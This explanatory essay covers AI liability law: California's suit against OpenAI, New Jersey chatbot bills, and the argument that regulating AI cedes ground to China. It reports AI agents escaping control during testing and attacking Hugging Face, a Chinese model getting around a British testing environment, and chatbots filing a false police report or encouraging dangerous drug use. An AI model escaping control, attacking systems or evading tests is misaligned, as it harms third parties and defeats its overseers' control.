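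### California's suit over unsafe testing

California's suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models, not what ChatGPT says to users. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI had told the public that its tests were strictly controlled.

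OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta relies on two laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If OpenAI's assurances about its tests were misleading, the state can win under this law without proving that an agent injured anyone.

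The second law covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares, such as when a factory pollutes a river. Bonta argues that unsafe tests endanger everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from them. It is unclear whether judges will interpret public nuisance this broadly. California courts have applied it to companies that promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer.

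California wants court orders to stop the practices, and it wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, and $5 billion if it counted one violation by both for each of a million misled Californians. The orders to stop the practices may matter even more to OpenAI than how the judge counts violations, because they could limit how it develops new models.

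OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that it cooperated, saying OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

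Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry. Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving other developers' models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. But the Hugging Face attack was unusually serious, and OpenAI can't escape liability by pointing to other companies' conduct.

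The nonprofits may have more trouble than the state because, since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general is exempt from this requirement. The exemption matters for tests that put many people at risk but have injured few so far. Without a suit by the state, perhaps only Hugging Face and its customers could have brought claims over the July attack.

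### Why California sued a local company

The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack led Bonta to sue. In September 2025, after a family had sued over a teenager's suicide, he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He could already have used the Unfair Competition Law at that point. He opened an investigation into the attack a year later, served a subpoena at the end of September 2026 and sued within seven weeks.

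Bonta acted over the loss of some data but not over the alleged deaths, which were much worse, so the severity of the harm can't explain his choice. The break-in was probably easier to prove. A company can argue that a troubled user would have come to harm anyway, but OpenAI had publicly admitted that its own agents attacked Hugging Face. Bonta also had a personal stake, because he had approved OpenAI's restructuring based on promises about safety, and critics had already called the deal too weak.

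Elections explain the other states' suits better than California's. Six of the eight states that sued in October were about three weeks away from electing an attorney general, and Florida was due to elect one on the same day. Bonta sued 13 days after California's election, so he wasn't trying to win that race, though he may still hope to impress voters in a later one.

It probably matters more that Californians elect their attorney general separately from their governor. Newsom could veto a liability bill but not a lawsuit. A governor must also worry about a state budget that depends heavily on income tax from technology workers and investors, whereas few people would blame an attorney general for a shortfall.

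Existing law let Bonta act alone. The nuisance provisions date from 1872, so legislators didn't have to pass anything and OpenAI had no bill to lobby against. Florida and the eight other states also relied heavily on general consumer protection law. These laws apply to every business, so the suits would probably survive most proposals in Congress to override state AI laws.

Bonta may also have been bolder because OpenAI couldn't avoid penalties for its past conduct by leaving California, and had told him it would stay. But its tests are easier to move than its customers. If OpenAI moved its research to another state, a Californian court might find it harder to control future tests there, much as California's permit rules didn't apply to Uber's test cars in Arizona. California could still sue if those tests harmed people in California, or if OpenAI misled Californians about them.

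Bonta showed no fear of losing OpenAI. His complaint, like Newsom's veto letter, mentions California's importance to the AI industry, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Newsom. He argues that AI will deliver economic growth and scientific breakthroughs only if developers build it safely. He also said that working on a new technology doesn't put anyone "above the law" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

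### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey legislators want to settle in advance the question that Florida has asked a court to decide. Assembly Bill 5607 would define chatbots as products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that injured users could sue for their actual losses and legal costs. The state could seek $5,000 for each violation of the bill's specific requirements, which include limits on how companies use chat records.

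The bill would give providers a duty to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user". Taken literally, this goes further than ordinary strict product liability, which normally requires a victim to show that the product was defective. But it is narrower in protecting only users, so the people shot at Florida State University and the company that OpenAI's agents attacked would probably need to rely on other law.

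A second New Jersey bill, introduced in May, is more cautious. It would fine companies $20,000 each time they failed to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct, but a company could defend itself by showing that it had made reasonable efforts.

New Jersey, like Colorado, is small enough that a developer could credibly threaten to withdraw its chatbot from the state. Local businesses would have less choice, because the strict-liability bill also covers companies that only make a chatbot available. A New Jersey bank that puts a chatbot on its website could be liable for the developer's mistakes, and it can't easily move its customers out of state. The bank could drop the chatbot or demand that the developer cover the bank's losses.

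Ross Barnes, an AI consultant, told Giella that if one state treated chatbots as products, others would follow and companies would build to the strictest standard. That is plausible for safeguards that cost little to extend to everyone, but less likely for expensive ones, because a developer can often tell which state a user is in.

The bill passed its first committee 5 to 1, with one abstention, on 19 October. To become law, it still needs the approval of the appropriations committee, both chambers and Governor Mikie Sherrill.

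### Investment since the suits

There is no public sign so far that the suits have driven AI investment out of California or Florida. In its replies, OpenAI asked for industry-wide standards and didn't threaten to move. But Florida's suit is only six months old and California's less than three weeks, and companies usually plan offices and data centres years ahead.

OpenAI's market value won't settle the question either. Florida's complaint put it at more than $850 billion in June, up from about $17 billion less than four years earlier. Any change since then might reflect better models, competition or worries about AI shares in general.

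OpenAI would also struggle to find a safer place to do business within the United States. About a quarter of Americans live in the ten states that have sued it, and it would lose far more than $400,000 if it stopped serving them. The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI too.

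## Rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate

OpenAI can't avoid American lawsuits by moving to another state, but the fear that lawsuits will help China catch up, in military power as well as in business, doesn't depend on any company moving. The argument needs four premises:

1. Liability slows developers down.
2. China doesn't slow its own developers.
3. The lead that a country gains by going faster will last.
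4. Losing that lead would be worse than the harm that liability prevents.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) and argues that it fails to achieve its own goals. The paper covers regulation in general, so some of its evidence applies only loosely to lawsuits.

### The argument in its supporters' words

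When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI warned the White House that year of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition.

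David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously wouldn't. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had earlier said, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter post, quotes Schmidt and traces the argument back to disputes unrelated to chatbots. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, for instance, told a congressional hearing on privacy that American companies needed freedom to work on facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese ones.

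Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security, but that a pause would hand power to adversaries. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Amodei called in September 2026 for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI.

### Does liability slow developers?

Lawsuits cost money, and a court order can stop a test or delay a release. But a claim for damages doesn't usually prevent a company from training its next model, and people who argue that liability would slow American companies down rarely estimate by how many months. Abiri cites figures for private AI investment in 2024 of $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. If American developers had paid $5 billion of that in damages, they would still have had about eleven times as much as their Chinese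 competitors. The comparison leaves out government spending, which is substantial in China.

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that regulators can do the same job faster, but not that companies move faster with rules than without them.

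Some of the other evidence is weaker. Companies that passed their sandbox tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they were probably stronger to begin with. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The article's more modest claim, that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, has much better support. It also fits Viscusi and Moore's finding that moderate liability increased manufacturers' research while very high liability reduced it.

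### China's rules for its own companies

China regulates its AI companies, contrary to what Sacks and Schmidt suggested. Its rules have covered recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and public generative AI services since August 2023. Companies must file details of their algorithms and pass security assessments, and their services must respect "core socialist values". The 2023 rules also make a provider responsible for generated content as if it had produced it itself.

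Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while Chinese regulators assessed it. American law has no comparable step before a chatbot's release. China's process later became quicker, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The Chinese government had also softened the 2023 rules before adopting them, dropping an unrealistic accuracy requirement and a plan to license every service in advance.

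China has kept adding requirements. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that the government had written nearly 200 key AI standards by August.

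Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks these rules are less strict than they look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she argues that they give the public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the government wants it to grow. In a passage that Abiri quotes, Zhang writes that this leniency may give Chinese companies "a short-term competitive advantage" over American and European ones. She also warns that the leniency could lead to accidents.

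The evidence suggests that China is strict about political content and more relaxed about harm to consumers. The reason for a delay matters a great deal to someone a model has injured, but it doesn't affect the strategic argument, because a censor's review holds up a model just as a safety test does.

### Chinese courts and local governments

Chinese courts have made AI companies pay for harm, but cautiously. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. The court found that the company had failed to take reasonable care, partly because it gave users no warning and rights holders no way to complain. It awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

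The developer won a later case in Hangzhou. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so the developer would owe damages only if it had been careless. The court found that it had not been. It rejected strict liability partly because that might hold back the industry. Florida is asking an American court to reach the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT.

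American developers probably face more liability at home than Chinese developers do, mainly because American damages awards can be much larger. The second premise is therefore partly right about lawsuits, though it is wrong about regulation as a whole.

Chinese cities also compete for AI companies. Shanghai's 2022 AI law lets officials draw up a list of minor violations that they won't punish. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that technology companies in both China and the United States have become regulators alongside central and local governments. To get the treatment they want, these companies exploit differences between local rules and take advantage of local officials' wish to protect their own industries. But China's central government decides which local experiments spread nationwide, so it could stop a race to the bottom among cities.

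On 3 November 2026 China's national planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. It had made a similar promise on 31 July, according to TMTPost (2026), and Caixin (2026) noted that China still had no single national law on AI. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, promised safety standards covering a model's whole life and said developers should report incidents promptly. He also promised transition periods, lower compliance costs and sandboxes with more room for trial and error, National Business Daily (2026) reports. An American governor worried about investment might make similar promises, none of which would give injured people a new right to compensation.

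### How long does a lead last?

Abiri's main evidence that leads are short comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. The best American model's rating was 9.3 per cent above the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and only 1.7 per cent above it in February 2025. These percentages are hard to interpret because the rating scale has no natural zero. If the Chinese models' ratings on those two dates were about 1,150 and 1,350, users would have preferred the American model about 65 per cent of the time in January 2024 and about 53 per cent in February 2025.

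Abiri attributes the change to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model comparable to one of OpenAI's for $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

Chinese developers have stayed close since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models assessed by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026). American companies have since released stronger models and keep others for internal use, so the best Chinese models remain some months behind. Abiri was right that the American lead is short, but it still exists. If the Arena gap had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have closed by about May 2025.

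The gap in test scores can also close while the gap in time stays the same. Once two models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores are almost the same, even if one reached that level a year earlier. The American lead on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, probably in part because the test had become too easy.

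How far liability could shorten America's lead over China depends on how China keeps up. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, developers in both countries take a year to build each new generation of models, and liability slows only the Americans.

| Delay to each American generation | Lead after three generations if China works independently | Lead if China copies American advances six months later |
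|---|---|---|
| 2% (about a week) | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 10% (about five weeks) | 2.4 months | 6 months |
| 25% (three months) | China leads by 3 months | 6 months |

Slowing US developers would also slow Chinese developers if the Chinese mostly copy US work. But if Chinese developers work independently, even a moderate US delay matters because it recurs with every generation of models.

Yang Jianlei (2026), writing in a Communist Party journal, concedes that China has long been better at improving existing technology than at finding new approaches. DeepSeek's cheap training methods suggest that this is changing. Yang also concedes that China still depends on other countries for the best training chips. If chips are the main thing holding China back, American export controls protect the United States' lead far more than lenient liability law does.

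Critics of the strategic argument have also changed their reasoning. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks argued that the American lead was large enough to leave time for safety rules. Abiri now argues that the lead is too short to justify giving up safety rules. Both points are reasonable, but a supporter of the strategic argument could fairly complain that critics seem to treat a lead of any size as a reason to regulate.

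### Is losing the lead worse than the harm?

The best reply to Abiri is that even a short lead can matter. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. If a country can find weaknesses in a rival's power grid six months before the rival can, it has a real advantage during those months. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead might grow.

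Abiri answers that a country racing without safeguards also endangers itself, through cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. The claim that deregulation "guarantees" such uncontrollable systems is too strong, but recent events support the general point. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British testing environment in August, according to The Straits Times.

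Safeguards can also make models less useful for security work. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July attack because American models were more tightly restricted.

Much of what liability deters has little to do with national power. Damages against a developer whose chatbot encouraged a teenager to take dangerous drugs, for example, can leave military projects unaffected. American law already protects contractors from many claims over equipment they built to the government's specifications. Consumer sales do help pay for research with military uses, but damages would have to be very large to make much difference to developers' large research budgets. A court order that stopped a company from testing its most advanced models would be a more serious concern.

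### Do Chinese officials blame lax American rules?

In their recent public statements, Chinese officials don't cite weak American rules as a reason for weak Chinese ones. One might expect them to if each country were holding back on regulation because the other did.

The strongest of these statements is *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay published under the name Qing Yuan in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could eventually threaten human survival. Qing blames export controls and exclusive groups of countries for the lack of cooperation, and does not complain that the United States regulates too little. Qing also defends each country's right to govern AI in its own way and asks that industry have room to experiment. Zhou even describes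 the United States as moving away from its traditional hands-off policy.

American officials say they can't slow down because China won't. Beijing, however, sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back and has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. Some Western analysts partly sympathise with Beijing's view. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but doesn't want it to become a cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry.

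Public statements are limited evidence, because China debates policy largely in private. Some officials worry about the race, and in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar remarks. MIRI is an American research institute that wants international limits on advanced AI, and it chose hopeful examples. The collection therefore shows that Chinese leaders are willing to talk about restraint, but not how much they would accept.

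### How this differs from competing for a factory

Congress can stop Texas and California from undercutting each other, and the EU can do the same for its members, but no government has authority over both the United States and China. The place-of-harm rule also can't remove the incentive to be lenient, as it did in the two-state example, because neither country needs to attract the other's companies.

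The stakes also differ from those in competition for investment. A state can decide that a factory does more harm than it is worth and let its neighbour have it, but a country that lets its rival take a military lead has to worry about how the rival will use it. Power is relative, so if both countries' models improve equally, neither gains power over the other, though both may become richer and face greater risks.

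Abiri's title compares the result to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other. But if good rules slow a country only slightly and make it safer, as Abiri argues, each country should adopt them whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty. An agreement matters to the extent that Abiri's opponents are right that caution makes a country lose part of its lead.

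### What an agreement would need

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. At a summit in September 2026, the leaders of China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Limits on developing advanced models would be much harder to negotiate. In June, Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) found little sign of an arms control agreement.

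Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promises, since a dangerous training run can look much like a harmless one from outside. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China has not proposed this, but its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. Foreign inspectors would be harder to accept because they might learn trade or military secrets.

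The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a loss of control or a reportable incident. Experts have been preparing for this in unofficial talks. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds since 2019, according to CISS (2026). Thorbecke also wants direct channels between companies and researchers.

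China would have to believe that the terms of an agreement weren't designed to keep it behind, so the United States might have to offer concessions on chip exports. Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That might build trust, but it wouldn't restrain anyone's riskiest work.

An agreement on liability would be less ambitious and perhaps easier to reach. Competing countries have agreed on common liability rules in the shipping conventions without a higher government to impose them, although the United States stayed out. No treaty now obliges American and Chinese courts to enforce each other's judgments, so an American who won a case against a Chinese developer might struggle to collect. A treaty could require developers to carry insurance that pays victims wherever they live, and courts in both countries to enforce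 awards up to an agreed amount.

The treaty would also have to cover models like Kimi K3. Its developer, Moonshot, has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and alter a copy. Negotiators would have to decide whether Moonshot is liable when someone removes the safeguards from a copy and uses it to attack an American hospital.
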